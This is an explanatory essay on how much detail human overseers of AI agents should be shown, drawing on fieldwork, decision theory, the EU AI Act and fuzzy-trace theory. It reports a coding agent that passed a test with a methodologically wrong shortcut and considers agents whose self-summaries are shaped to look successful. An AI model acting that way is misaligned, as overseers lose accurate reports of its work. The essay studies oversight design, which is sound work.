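# How much detail human overseers of AI systems should be shown

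## What does an overseer need to be able to do?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means making people responsible for noticing when an AI system is wrong or harmful, and for acting on it. An overseer might be a doctor checking a scan that software has marked as suspicious, or an office worker supervising an AI agent. An agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that takes a goal in plain language, plans steps towards it and carries them out with software tools.

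Overseers rarely see everything the system did, only what a designer chose to put on the screen. They can miss a fault because the screen leaves it out, or because it shows more than they have time to search. How much to show depends first on what the overseer has to decide.

### Four jobs

A company might ask an agent to clean up its customer database by merging duplicate records and deleting dormant accounts. People can oversee this work at four points.

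An agent might pause before deleting 300 accounts and wait for someone to approve or refuse. Work stops until the approver responds, so they usually have seconds, perhaps a minute or two, to decide.

Someone watching the run must instead decide repeatedly whether to let the agent continue, pause it, redirect it or stop it. They have to act between the first sign of trouble and the first irreversible change. That window can be very short when an agent edits thousands of records a minute.

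A reviewer of finished work decides whether to accept it, repair it or roll it back. The decision can take an hour or a week, as long as the backup still exists and other departments have not started using the new data.

Another task is escalation, which means passing a case from an automated system or a junior reviewer to a person with more authority. If the reviewer finds two customers sharing one account, a manager may have to decide whether to restore the old data, tell the customers or suspend the agent. Managers often have hours or days to decide, but they did not see the run and depend on what others send them.

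These jobs do not replace one another. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, a 2024 post for the research organisation GovAI, Chan points out that real-time monitoring works best when a person or program can quickly judge the flagged behaviour, as when it plainly breaks a rule such as a limit on payments. Other harm can be recognised only long afterwards, and only if someone has kept a record.

### What the jobs require

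Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer that the research institute Data & Society published in July, divide oversight slightly differently. They put approval points and live watching together as real-time monitoring, call the review of finished work post-hoc auditing, and add steering, the instructions and limits that a user sets before the agent starts. In their account effective oversight has four components:

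- knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, and of how it tends to fail
- observation of its actions, including intermediate steps and assumptions
- control over its behaviour, for instance over which tools and data it may use
- intervention in time to stop or repair a failure

Intervention depends on knowledge, observation and control. A pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done. Yet in the agent systems that Passi and Singh observed, builders put most of their effort into intervention and some into control, and neglected knowledge and observation. Passi and Singh attribute this partly to practicality, since a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of an agent's work. Overseers then risk becoming "moral crumple zones", who absorb the blame for failures they had no real chance to prevent.

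Overseers who steer an agent also have to decide how much detail to give it. Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where a team tests coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary research tasks. The team argued over how much of the scientific method to put into the prompt. A sparse prompt left the agent to make its own assumptions, but a full one could "smuggle a solution" into the test. Outside the laboratory, users would also have to spell out so much in a full prompt that delegating the task would hardly save them work. In one small experiment, the agent did a little worse on the sparse prompt, but the full prompt cost more to run.

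### What overseers can be shown

Suppose the database agent merges 1,200 pairs of records and deletes 300 accounts. It has treated any two records with the same surname and address as one person, and so 60 of the merges join two different people, mostly husbands and wives or parents and grown-up children. A designer could show the run in any of these ways:

| Display | What it is | What it might contain here |
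|---|---|---|
| Status light | A colour or a one-word state | Green, "Completed" |
| Score | A number for quality, risk or confidence | Data quality 98.7 out of 100 |
| Explanation | The reason for a particular output | "Merged because surname and address match" |
| Trace | An account of the agent's steps for a person to read, often mixing actions, reasoning text, summaries and screenshots | Searched for duplicates, chose a matching rule, merged 1,200 pairs, deleted 300 accounts |
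| Log | The record that the surrounding software makes of the agent's actions | 1,500 entries, each with a time, record numbers and the change |
| Self-report | The agent's own message about what it did | "I merged 1,200 duplicates and removed 300 dormant accounts." |
| Incident report | An account of something that went wrong, for the people who must deal with it | Two customers share an account; likely cause, number affected, whether a backup exists |

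The light, the score and the self-report could look the same after a faultless run. The log contains all 60 bad merges, but their entries have the same form as the other 1,140. The one-line explanation is more useful than any of these if the reader stops to think that families share surnames and addresses.

A longer display is not always more detailed, and the word "detail" covers at least three things. One is the amount of text. Passi and Singh describe a study in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, received a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and anyone auditing the answer from the raw log would have had to read 7,230 words.

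Reporting the score as 98.7314 instead of 98.7 makes it more precise but gives the reviewer of the database no new reason to act.

How finely a display distinguishes between a system's possible states matters most for oversight, and this is what "level of detail" means from here on. Any display sorts those states into groups and makes every state in a group look alike. A finer display has more groups, but the extra groups help with a decision only if they separate cases that call for different actions. Suppose one more line of text on the screen split the 1,200 merges into 1,100 where the dates of birth also matched and 100 where they did not. If all 60 errors were among the 100, the reviewer would have 100 merges to check instead of 1,200.

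Privacy can be a reason to show less detail, apart from any concern about the reader's attention. A full log of this run would contain a lot of customers' personal data. Chan suggests that in some cases it may be enough to know that an agent used a certain tool, without the exact inputs and outputs.

An overseer can remember a number from a display and still miss the meaning that should prompt a decision. Fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological account of memory and reasoning, distinguishes gist, the bottom-line meaning a person takes from information ("some customers were mixed up", as opposed to "none were"), from verbatim memory of the exact words or numbers ("60 of 1,200").

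### Two cases from the laboratory

In one task from the fieldwork, an agent got an acceptable answer by a faulty method. It had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The laboratory's rule is to compute an average for each fly and then average across the flies, but the agent used one fly to stand in for the whole group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's, so the answer fell within the allowed tolerance and the test counted it as correct. The lead researcher, Ryo, called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The team found the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

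In the other case, a small display was very useful but could not reveal every error. An agent had to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as stance (foot on the ground) or swing (foot in the air). Ryo first checked a plot of the movement of the two front leg tips over a couple of seconds. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they don't alternate, something went wrong earlier in the analysis. But the plot can look fine even when every label is off by one video frame, because the lines still alternate. An agent can introduce this error by carelessly moving data between the programming languages Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one.

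Passi and Singh conclude that transparency should be "actionable, not exhaustive", meaning that designers should highlight the cues that reveal a failure while someone can still act. They add that an expert on a high-stakes task probably needs detailed traces of actions and tools, while a novice may need alerts and simple summaries. This is plausible, but the fieldwork cannot establish it. It covers a single team, which mostly inspects runs after they finish instead of watching them live, and it does not measure how often people catch errors with different displays.

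### How to measure oversight

The obvious measure is accuracy, the share of cases an overseer judges correctly. It works badly when errors are rare. Imagine 1,010 agent sessions, of which 10 damaged customer records and 1,000 did no harm. The base rate, which is how common the problem is before anyone checks, is about 1%. Three overseers go through all of them:

| Overseer | Harmful sessions flagged (of 10) | Harmless sessions flagged (of 1,000) | Accuracy |
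|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 99.0% |
| Flags sparingly | 6 | 20 | 97.6% |
| Flags freely | 9 | 100 | 90.0% |

Ranking overseers by accuracy puts the one who does nothing first and the one who catches most of the damage last. The hit rate, which is the share of real problems an overseer flags, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless cases they flag, avoid this. The overseer who flags freely has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%, but only 9 of the 109 sessions they flag are harmful, because harmless sessions are much more common.

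How readily an overseer should flag sessions depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Going from 6 hits to 9 adds 80 false alarms, or about 27 for each extra session caught. That is worthwhile only if a damaged database is worse than 27 wasted checks.

Experiments on people who use AI advice often measure appropriate reliance, which means accepting the AI's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Someone who accepts everything will pass on every error, while rejecting everything removes the benefit of having the system. Researchers need to measure separately how often people accept right outputs and how often they accept wrong ones, because the overall rate of agreement with the AI cannot distinguish good judgment from habit.

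Time and confidence matter as well. A display that raises the hit rate but takes 20 minutes to read may suit a reviewer, but an approver with ten seconds can't use it. Overseers' confidence is worth comparing with their results, because a new display may make them more confident without helping them catch more problems. They then have less reason to ask for a second look and are probably worse off.

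All of these measures depend on someone deciding beforehand what counts as an error. If a study of the fruit-fly task had checked only the final number, it would have counted a reviewer's approval of the agent's work as correct and an objection as a false alarm.

### What European law asks for

The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring as examples. An agent that ranks a shop's job applicants would be high-risk, but one that tidies the shop's customer list probably would not be. Adding a human approver does not change a system's high-risk classification, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026).

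The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the oversight duty as amended to July 2026. Providers, the companies that supply high-risk systems, must enable overseers "as appropriate and proportionate" to do the following:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
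- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt

This is close to Passi and Singh's four components. On reliance, though, Article 14 warns about automation bias, which *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) describes as overtrust, but not about rejecting correct outputs. Awareness of this bias is also a modest goal, since people can know that they tend to over-rely on a system and still be unable to identify a wrong output. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier describe responsibility for reducing the bias as divided asymmetrically between providers and deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

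Article 13 covers what providers must give deployers. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions for use must include the system's purpose, its expected accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, known circumstances that could create risks, and, where relevant, help with interpreting outputs and logs. The information must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", but the article has no rule for cases where complete information would not be concise. It also doesn't name a metric, so it appears to allow a provider whose system rarely fails to report an accuracy figure as uninformative as the 99.0% in the table above.

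None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

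Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025, and by October 2026 had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Public comment on a draft standard for human oversight closed on 7 October, according to its entry at DIN, the German standards institute (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The European Commission's draft guidelines are not binding and cover only which systems count as high-risk, leaving compliance to later guidance. For now, designers have little besides the wording of Article 14 to tell them how much detail would satisfy it.

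## Can more information make a decision worse?

A theorem that the statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s supports showing overseers everything and trusting them to skip what they don't need, but only if they are ideal readers who understand everything on the screen without effort. Real overseers have limited attention, and the people who decide what they see sometimes want a particular decision.

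### Blackwell's theorem

The theorem compares two displays of the same system. One display is finer than another if someone could produce the other from it alone, by merging categories or adding random noise. For example, a log is finer than a status light if a program can compute the light's state from the log. Statisticians call the coarser display a "garbling" of the finer one.

Blackwell showed that this is equivalent to a claim about decisions. According to QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, one signal is at least as informative as another if "every Bayesian decision maker" can expect to do at least as well with it. A Bayesian decision maker updates probabilities correctly on new evidence and then takes the action with the best expected result.

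Half of the proof is easy. An approver who knows what she would do for each colour of the status light can work out the colour from the log, ignore the rest and do the same thing. So the log can't lower her expected result, and it improves that result whenever it gives her good reason to act differently. The harder half shows that if one display is at least as good as another for every possible decision, the second must be a garbling of the first. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) extended the result to displays with infinitely many possible readings.

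Many pairs of displays have no ranking. For example, a flag for actions that touch customer data can't be computed from a flag for actions that cost over $1,000, or vice versa, so the better flag depends on the decision. If only two states matter, such as harmful and harmless, Blackwell found that the comparison depends only on the two kinds of error. One alarm is then better for every reader if it gives no more false alarms than the other at any given hit rate.

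A coarse summary can also be as good as the full record. If each state has one best action, a summary loses nothing for a given decision as long as it distinguishes states that call for different actions, even if it merges states that call for the same one. This requirement is much weaker than Blackwell's, which covers every decision at once, so a summary that loses nothing for an approver may be useless to someone investigating an incident.

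### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, an agent asks permission before each action. One action in five touches production data, the live data a business runs on. A quarter of those actions change data that has no backup, and only these are harmful. Approving a harmful action counts as a loss of 100 points. Blocking a harmless one counts as a loss of 10, because someone then has to do the work by hand. Correct decisions lose no points.

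Out of 1,000 actions, 800 don't touch production data, 150 touch production data that has a backup, and 50 are harmful. An approver who sees nothing should approve them all, because the average loss per action is 5 for approving everything and 9.5 for blocking everything.

The overseer now sees a single flag, "touches production". She approves the 800 actions without the flag. Approving the 200 flagged actions would lead to a loss of 5,000, while blocking them leads to a loss of 1,500, so she blocks them. The average loss falls to 1.5 per action.

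The full log also has a line that shows whether the affected data has a backup. A perfect reader would make no mistakes with the log, but suppose the approver misses that line with probability *m* and approves the action whenever she does. Her average loss is 0.05 × *m* × 100, or 5*m*. Once *m* exceeds 0.3, she does worse with the log than with the flag, although the log contains everything the flag does.

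This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem. If she could reliably find "touches production" in the log, she could block on that alone, and her loss would never exceed 1.5. But in the example, when she misses that line, she also misses the production access. She takes in a garbling of the log, and nobody could reconstruct the flag from it.

Two flags, one for production data and one for a missing backup, bring the cost to 0. A single flag for actions that involve production data and have no backup would do the same, because the approver treats the other 950 actions alike.

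Reading takes time as well. Suppose a log costs 1 to read and a flag 0.05, and that the approver misses the decisive line one time in ten:

| Display | Wrong decisions | Reading | Total per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production flag | 1.50 | 0.05 | 1.55 |
| Full log for every action | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Production flag, then the log for flagged actions | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Two flags | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

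The log is now only slightly better than the single flag. If the approver reads it only for flagged actions, the total is halved, and the approver would probably also read each log more carefully.

Two flags work so much better because the designer knew in advance what makes an action harmful. If the agent emails customer records to a stranger, both flags may stay off, and only the log shows what happened. Suppose a share *u* of actions does unforeseen harm, also with a loss of 100 each, and a log reader misses a tenth of it. The expected loss per action is then 0.1 + 100*u* with the flags and 1.5 + 10*u* with the log. Reading every log is worthwhile only if *u* is above about 1.6%, which is a lot of unforeseen harm for a mature system, though maybe not for a new one.

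### Limited attention

In economics, Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, describes people who cannot take everything in. Their actions can depend on what they observe only through a channel with finite Shannon capacity. This capacity limits how much uncertainty messages can remove, measured in bits. If the possible states have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the uncertainty is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all of them. A question with two equally likely answers takes one bit to settle, while a question with a near-certain answer takes much less on average.

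By this measure, the production flag carries 0.72 bits per action and the pair of flags carries 0.88. The flag for "production data, no backup" carries only 0.29 bits because it is nearly always off, but it omits nothing the approver needs. A full log might hold thousands of bits, most of them irrelevant to the approver.

Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2023) argue in *Rational Inattention* that people can digest little of the information available, so what they know depends largely on what they choose to attend to. If people choose what to ignore, it is harder to explain how extra detail could make a decision worse. A reader who can skip the extra detail without effort can't be worse off by her own standards. So if extra detail does harm, either the useful line gets harder to find as the log grows, as in the worked example, or the reader puts in less effort than her employer would like.

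In *Attention Management*, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) analyse a reader who puts too little effort into reading. The sender wants her to decide well and does not share the effort, but can only remove information, not make her read it. They prove that full information is always best if and only if there is just one issue to learn about. For example, if all that matters is whether an action is harmful, withholding evidence can only leave the reader knowing less. With several issues, she may focus on one when the sender would prefer another, and removing some detail can redirect her effort.

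In *Optimal Attention Management* (2020) Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei work this out for a teacher and a student. The answer to each exam question is true (1), false (−1) or uncertain (0). The student loses marks according to the square of the distance between his answer and the right one. His effort is *κ* times the squared distance that his beliefs move, where *κ* is the price of attention. He will keep two neighbouring messages apart only if

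difference in answers ≥ √*κ* × difference in beliefs.

If the teacher reveals everything, neighbouring answers differ by 1 and the beliefs behind them by √2, so the student gives full attention only if *κ* is at most ½. True and false differ by 2, so distinguishing them is worth the effort as long as *κ* is at most 2.

When attention takes a moderate amount of effort, the teacher does best by distorting what she tells the student. At the lower end of this range, she should present some true or false answers as uncertain. At the higher end, she should present some uncertain answers as leaning toward true or false. Both distortions lead the student to learn more of what affects his marks.

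This is a fragile basis for hiding things from overseers, because the teacher has to know how much effort attention takes the student, and the student has to know exactly how the teacher distorts the information. Lipnowski and colleagues also note that the effort in their model depends on how much someone learns, which fits processing available data better than deciphering a message. An approver who overlooks a line in a long log is having trouble deciphering a message. A closer parallel is a model of courts they cite by Lester, Persico and Visschers, in which a judge decides which evidence the jury may consider and jurors then choose what to examine, which takes effort. In some examples, excluding evidence reduces sentencing errors.

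### More facts and more confidence

In *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965), Stuart Oskamp had eight clinical psychologists and 24 psychology students read about a real man's life in four instalments. After each instalment, they answered the same 25 questions about the man's behaviour and attitudes and estimated how likely their answers were to be right. Each question had five options, so guessing would give 20% accuracy. Accuracy rose from 26% after the first instalment to 28% after the last, while average confidence rose from 33% to 53%.

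The experiment used a single case, and accuracy stayed so close to guessing that the extra pages may have had little bearing on the questions. Even an ideal reader might not have become more accurate, but would not have become so much more confident. The experiment is therefore better evidence about confidence than about information overload.

*Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy* (Slovic, 1973), a talk to investment researchers, described an experiment with experts working in their own field. Big Al (2020) reproduces the passage in an investing blog post, *Study of Horse Handicappers*. Eight experienced horse-race handicappers chose, from 88 variables in past-performance charts, the five they would most want when ranking the horses in a race. They did the same for 10, 20 and 40 variables, and made predictions with each of the four amounts.

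On average, the eight participants were as accurate with five variables as with 40, but all of them became more confident as they received more. With more information, three became less accurate, two improved and three stayed about the same. With only eight people, the experiment could easily have missed a small gain or loss.

Slovic also had the handicappers judge races a second time. The more information they had, the more their rankings changed between the two attempts, including their choice of winner. If a company's reviewers behaved the same way, longer logs would make their decisions less consistent, even if average accuracy stayed the same.

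The handicappers were experts who picked their own five variables, so the result supports short displays only when someone who knows the task chooses what they show. Their predictions might have been much worse with five variables picked at random from the 88.

Later experiments by Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008), in *Effects of Amount of Information on Judgment Accuracy and Confidence*, found a milder version of the same pattern. As people received more relevant information, their confidence rose more than their accuracy. Experiments on agents' traces have also found gains in confidence.

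None of this shows that detail makes people less accurate. *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse* (Kelly, 2015) comes closer. Across 19 experiments with 10,895 participants and 724 professional sports games, people who first predicted details, such as how many hits each baseball team would get, were worse at predicting who would win. Kelly ruled out fatigue and inattention as explanations. However, participants had to predict the details, which is different from seeing them on a screen. The nearest equivalent in oversight is probably a review form with 20 small questions before the one about whether to accept the work.

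Clinical researchers almost universally recommend that clinicians temper their confidence, according to *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* (Miller, Spengler and Spengler, 2015). This advice about overconfidence does not help someone choose between two displays.

### When the sender wants a particular answer

A sender with an interest in the outcome can steer even a perfectly rational reader without lying. The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor wants convictions, and a judge convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Thirty percent of defendants are guilty. The judge would acquit everyone if she had no evidence and convict only the guilty 30% if she had all of it. The prosecutor chooses an investigation that gives the result "guilty" for every guilty defendant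 and for three-sevenths of the innocent ones. Half of the defendants with that result are guilty, so the judge convicts all of them, which is 60% of all defendants.

The model assumes that the prosecutor picks the investigation before knowing its result and can't hide the result afterwards, and that the judge knows how the investigation works. These assumptions favour the judge. A designer who can choose what to show after seeing the outcome can mislead more easily.

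The same method works on the approver in the production-data example. At those costs, she should approve an action if the chance of harm is at most 1 in 11. Suppose a vendor, tired of complaints about blocked work, adds a "low risk" label to the existing production flag. The vendor puts it on all 150 harmless production actions and on 15 of the 50 harmful ones. Exactly 1 in 11 of the 165 labelled actions is harmful, so she has no reason to refuse them. Blocked actions fall from 200 to 35. The 15 harmful actions that get through cost 1,500, the same as blocking the 150 harmless ones did before.

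So the more informative display leaves the approver no better off, and the vendor gets the whole benefit. If she took "low risk" to mean harmless, the vendor could label all 50 harmful actions "low risk" and her loss would rise to 5,000. If she had no production flag to begin with, the vendor would do best to show her nothing, because she would then approve everything. An agent that summarises its own work could have a similar influence if its training has given it reason to look successful.

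A sender with a stake in the decision can also hide a fact by showing more information. Using a model of limited attention, Persson (2013) finds in *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload* that a provider may deliberately overload a reader to conceal information, and that competition between providers can also cause overload. Persson therefore sees a role for rules about the format of disclosures as well as their content. For example, a vendor who has to disclose missing backups could comply with one line in a 40-page log. If that pushed *m* close to 1, the approver would approve almost every harmful action.

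### Watching decisions and watching results

People may also behave differently when they know how much others can see. In economic models of delegation, one person (the principal) gives a task to another (the agent). Bengt Holmström showed in 1979 that more information about the agent never hurts the principal if she can tie pay to everything she observes. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) examines the case where she can't and the agent mainly wants to look capable.

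Prat's numbers can be applied to a manager who oversees a reviewer. Suppose half of all actions are harmful and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Half of all reviewers are able. An able reviewer always recognises a harmful action but can only guess about a harmless one, while other reviewers always guess. Neither the manager nor the reviewer knows whether the reviewer is able.

If the manager learns only whether each decision was right, a right decision raises the estimated probability that the reviewer is able from 1/2 to 3/5, and a wrong one lowers it to 1/3. The reviewer therefore does best by being right as often as possible, so she follows her own judgment and is right 5/8 of the time.

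If the manager also sees what the reviewer decided, and expects her to follow her judgment, the estimates look like this:

| Reviewer's decision | Action was harmful | Action was harmless |
|---|---|---|
| "Harmful" | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| "Harmless" | 0 | 1/2 |

Saying "harmful" never makes the reviewer look worse than saying "harmless", and it makes her look better if the action turns out to be harmful, so she says "harmful" whatever she thinks. Because of the extra information, her decisions are now right only half the time, and the manager no longer learns anything about her ability.

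This happens because able reviewers do better than others almost entirely at recognising harmful actions. If they also recognised harmless actions at least three-quarters of the time, a reviewer would follow her own judgment even when the manager could see her decisions. The manager should then look at the decisions, since they would help identify the able reviewers.

Prat also finds that the less likely a principal is to see the consequences of an agent's decisions, the less safe it is for her to watch the decisions themselves, because "conformism is deterred only by the fear of failure." This is a problem for human oversight because after a reviewer blocks an action, usually nobody finds out whether it would have done harm. A manager who counts approvals and blocks but rarely learns how they turned out may be training reviewers to block everything that looks risky.

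Some suggestive evidence comes from finance. Prat points to a 1992 comparison by Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny in which US pension funds did worse than mutual funds, even though professional investors monitor the pension funds more closely. That fits the theory, but the two kinds of fund differ in many other ways.

Prat's argument does not justify showing overseers an AI agent's results but not its actions. Prat assumes that the principal can judge from a decision's consequences whether it was right. In the fruit-fly task, the answer looked right, and the fault was visible only in the method. An overseer who waits for the consequences of a deletion may also be too late to undo it. Prat's argument would apply to an AI agent only if its training had rewarded it for actions that look good to an observer.

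*Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer, 1995) gives another reason why a principal might want to know less. Suppose a company warns the supplier of an AI agent that it will end the contract after any loss of data. If data is lost and the company can easily find out that the supplier is generally competent and was unlucky this time, it will want to keep the supplier. The supplier can foresee this, so it takes the warning less seriously and is less careful from the start. If the company could not investigate, it would carry out the threat, and the supplier would have more reason to be careful.

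The argument holds only if the supplier's care depends on the threat and the company cannot bind itself in advance. It also has to be weighed against the other uses of an investigation, such as preventing the next loss. A fixed penalty in the contract would help only if the company could not waive it later, and Crémer shows that better information makes a promise not to renegotiate harder to believe.

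## Do people decide from details or from overall meaning?

An approver who notices the decisive line in a log still has to interpret it correctly, and two people who remember the same number can interpret it differently. According to fuzzy-trace theory, which the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd have developed since about 1990, adults mostly base decisions on what a number means to them, even when they know the number and could calculate with it.

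### Two memories of the same message

According to fuzzy-trace theory, people form a verbatim representation and a gist in parallel and store them separately. Reyna (2012), in *A new intuitionism*, calls it a popular misconception that people first store the exact words and later derive the gist from them.

Much of the evidence comes from memory for sentences. Someone who has read "The bird is in the cage" and "The cage is under the table" may later mistakenly claim to have read "The bird is under the table", which follows from them. If people derived the overall meaning, or gist, from their memory of the wording, then remembering the wording should be positively correlated with accepting new sentences that fit the meaning. In experiments by Reyna and Kiernan, the two were unrelated shortly after reading. After a week they were positively correlated, because by then people relied on gist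 to judge both the original sentences and the new ones. The correlation was negative when people remembered the wording better, because they had seen the sentences repeatedly and took the test sooner. They used their memory of the wording to reject new sentences that only fit the meaning.

A reviewer could make the same mistake with a trace. She might read that an agent copied a customer table and then deleted some accounts, and a week later remember reading that it had backed up those accounts. Anyone investigating the deletion should check the trace instead of relying on her memory.

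Exact memory can even interfere with reasoning. Reyna describes experiments in which people reasoned better about quantities after the researchers took the numbers away. In those problems, however, the numbers led people toward a wrong answer while the gist supported the right one, so the experiments don't show that removing numbers helps in general.

### The simplest distinction that works

People form several gists of the same information, from coarse to fine. The coarsest gist of a quantity is categorical (some or none), the next is ordinal (more or less), and finer grades follow, up to the exact figure. According to the theory, people start with the categorical gist and move to a finer one only if the first doesn't distinguish their options. A manager choosing between an agent that damaged three records last month and one that damaged none can decide from "some or none". If the second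 agent had damaged 40 instead, she would need "more or less". She would need the actual figures only if, say, the agent that did less damage also cost more to run.

Readers categorize a number by what it means to them as well as by its size. Reyna's example is that a 20% chance of rain is low, while a 20% chance of a heart attack is high. Readers can also treat a chance above zero as zero.

To choose, people retrieve a value from long-term memory, such as "saving some people is better than saving none", and apply it to the gist of the options. Someone without that value could fully understand the options and still have no preference.

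### The disease problem

The standard test is a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. A disease will kill 600 people unless someone acts. One group of participants chooses between saving 200 people for certain and a gamble with a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody. Another group reads the same options described as deaths, and chooses between 400 people dying for certain and a gamble with a 1/3 chance that nobody dies and a 2/3 chance that all 600 die.

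If 200 of the 600 live, 400 die, so the two groups face the same choice. Yet 72% of the first group took the sure option, compared with 22% of the second, according to *Exactly*, a 2013 post by Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson on the research blog Data Colada. This change in preference with the wording is called a framing effect.

Fuzzy-trace theory explains it by comparing the options at each level:

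| Level | "Saved" wording: sure option or gamble | "Die" wording: sure option or gamble | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical | Some saved, or else some saved or none saved | Some die, or else some die or none die | The sure option for "saved", the gamble for "die" |
| Ordinal | Fewer saved with a higher chance, or more with a lower chance | Fewer die with a higher chance, or more with a lower chance | Neither |
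| Exact | 200, or 1/3 × 600 = 200 | 400, or 2/3 × 600 = 400 | Neither |

Most people decide from the categorical gist because it is enough to separate the options, and more precise detail doesn't change their minds. They prefer saving some people to perhaps saving none when the options are described as lives saved, and they prefer perhaps having no deaths to certainly having some when the options are described as deaths.

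Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory explains these choices differently. It holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life saved or lost adds less than the one before. Using the square root to illustrate this, saving 200 people is worth √200, or 14.1, while a 1/3 chance of saving 600 is worth only ⅓ × √600, or 8.2. For deaths, 400 certain deaths are worth −√400, or −20, while a 2/3 chance of 600 deaths is worth −⅔ × √600, or −16.3. So prospect theory also predicts that people will choose the sure option when the wording is "saved" and the gamble when it is "die".

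Prospect theory and fuzzy-trace theory give different roles to the gamble's 2/3 chance of saving nobody. In prospect theory, that chance contributes 2/3 × 0, or zero, to the gamble's value, so leaving it out of the description should make no difference. In fuzzy-trace theory, it matters because people base their choice on the possibility of saving none.

### What happens when part of the gamble is missing

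Reyna and Brainerd tested this by deleting one half of the gamble or the other:

| Version | "Saved" wording | "Die" wording | Framing effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero part deleted | 200 saved, or a 1/3 chance of 600 saved | 400 die, or a 2/3 chance that 600 die | Little or none |
| Complete | Both parts of the gamble | Both parts of the gamble | The usual size |
| Non-zero part deleted | 200 saved, or a 2/3 chance of none saved | 400 die, or a 1/3 chance that none die | Larger |

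Without the zero part, both options describe some people being saved, or both describe some people dying, so readers have to rely on the numbers, which are equal. Without the non-zero part, only the contrast between some and none remains. Participants did not have to guess the missing half, because it was in the introduction to the problem. All three versions therefore gave the same facts and differed only in how prominently they presented them. A designer who moves a line from an alert to a linked page changes its prominence in much the same way.

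Other variations also fit the theory. When the researchers replaced the numbers with vague words such as "some" and "many", the framing effect remained, and was largest when neither the outcomes nor the probabilities had numbers. The effect disappeared when they told people their choice would be carried out many times, because a gamble repeated that often is almost certain to save some people.

In 2010, Kühberger and Tanner used the same kinds of deletion to compare the two theories (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021, *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions*). Broniatowski (2019), in *Communicating Meaning in the Intelligence Enterprise*, counts their results among several that favour fuzzy-trace theory. Prospect theory can explain why wording still matters when the numbers are removed, because people still see gains and losses from a reference point. It is harder for the theory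 to explain why the effect grows when the numbers are removed, or why it disappears when a term worth zero is removed.

Prospect theory does better than fuzzy-trace theory when probabilities are small. Its later version predicts that people will gamble on a small chance of a large gain, as buyers of lottery tickets do. If people considered only the contrast between having some money and having none, they would tend to keep their money. Prospect theory also gives a numerical prediction for any pair of options, whereas applying fuzzy-trace theory requires first working out which categories people will see.

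It isn't always obvious which category people will put an option in. In the disease problem, saving all 600 people has to count as saving "some" for the categories to favour the sure option. They would no longer favour it if a reader saw the gamble as "all or none" and compared that with "some".

### Does "200" mean "at least 200"?

Another explanation is that people read the two versions as different choices. Mandel argues in *Communicating numeric quantities in context* (2015) that many people take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be. Saving at least 200 is better than letting at least 400 die, so someone who takes the sure option in one version and the gamble in the other may be consistent.

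Mandel gave participants a similar problem about a war-torn region and asked how they had read the number in the sure option. Most (64%) chose "at least", while 30% chose "exactly" and 6% chose "at most". Only people who chose "at least" showed a framing effect. When the options described the outcome for everyone, as in "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved", the share who chose "at least" fell to 24% and the framing effect disappeared.

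If this were the whole explanation, adding "exactly" should remove the effect. In an experiment by Mandel, doing so reduced the gap between the two versions from 32 percentage points to 16, but the reduction was not statistically significant. Simmons and Nelson repeated the test with about 98 people per condition instead of about 38 and found a strong framing effect with "exactly" in place. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had also used "exactly" in class, where 63% of 250 students over two years took the sure option when it was described in terms of lives saved and 25% when it was described in terms of deaths.

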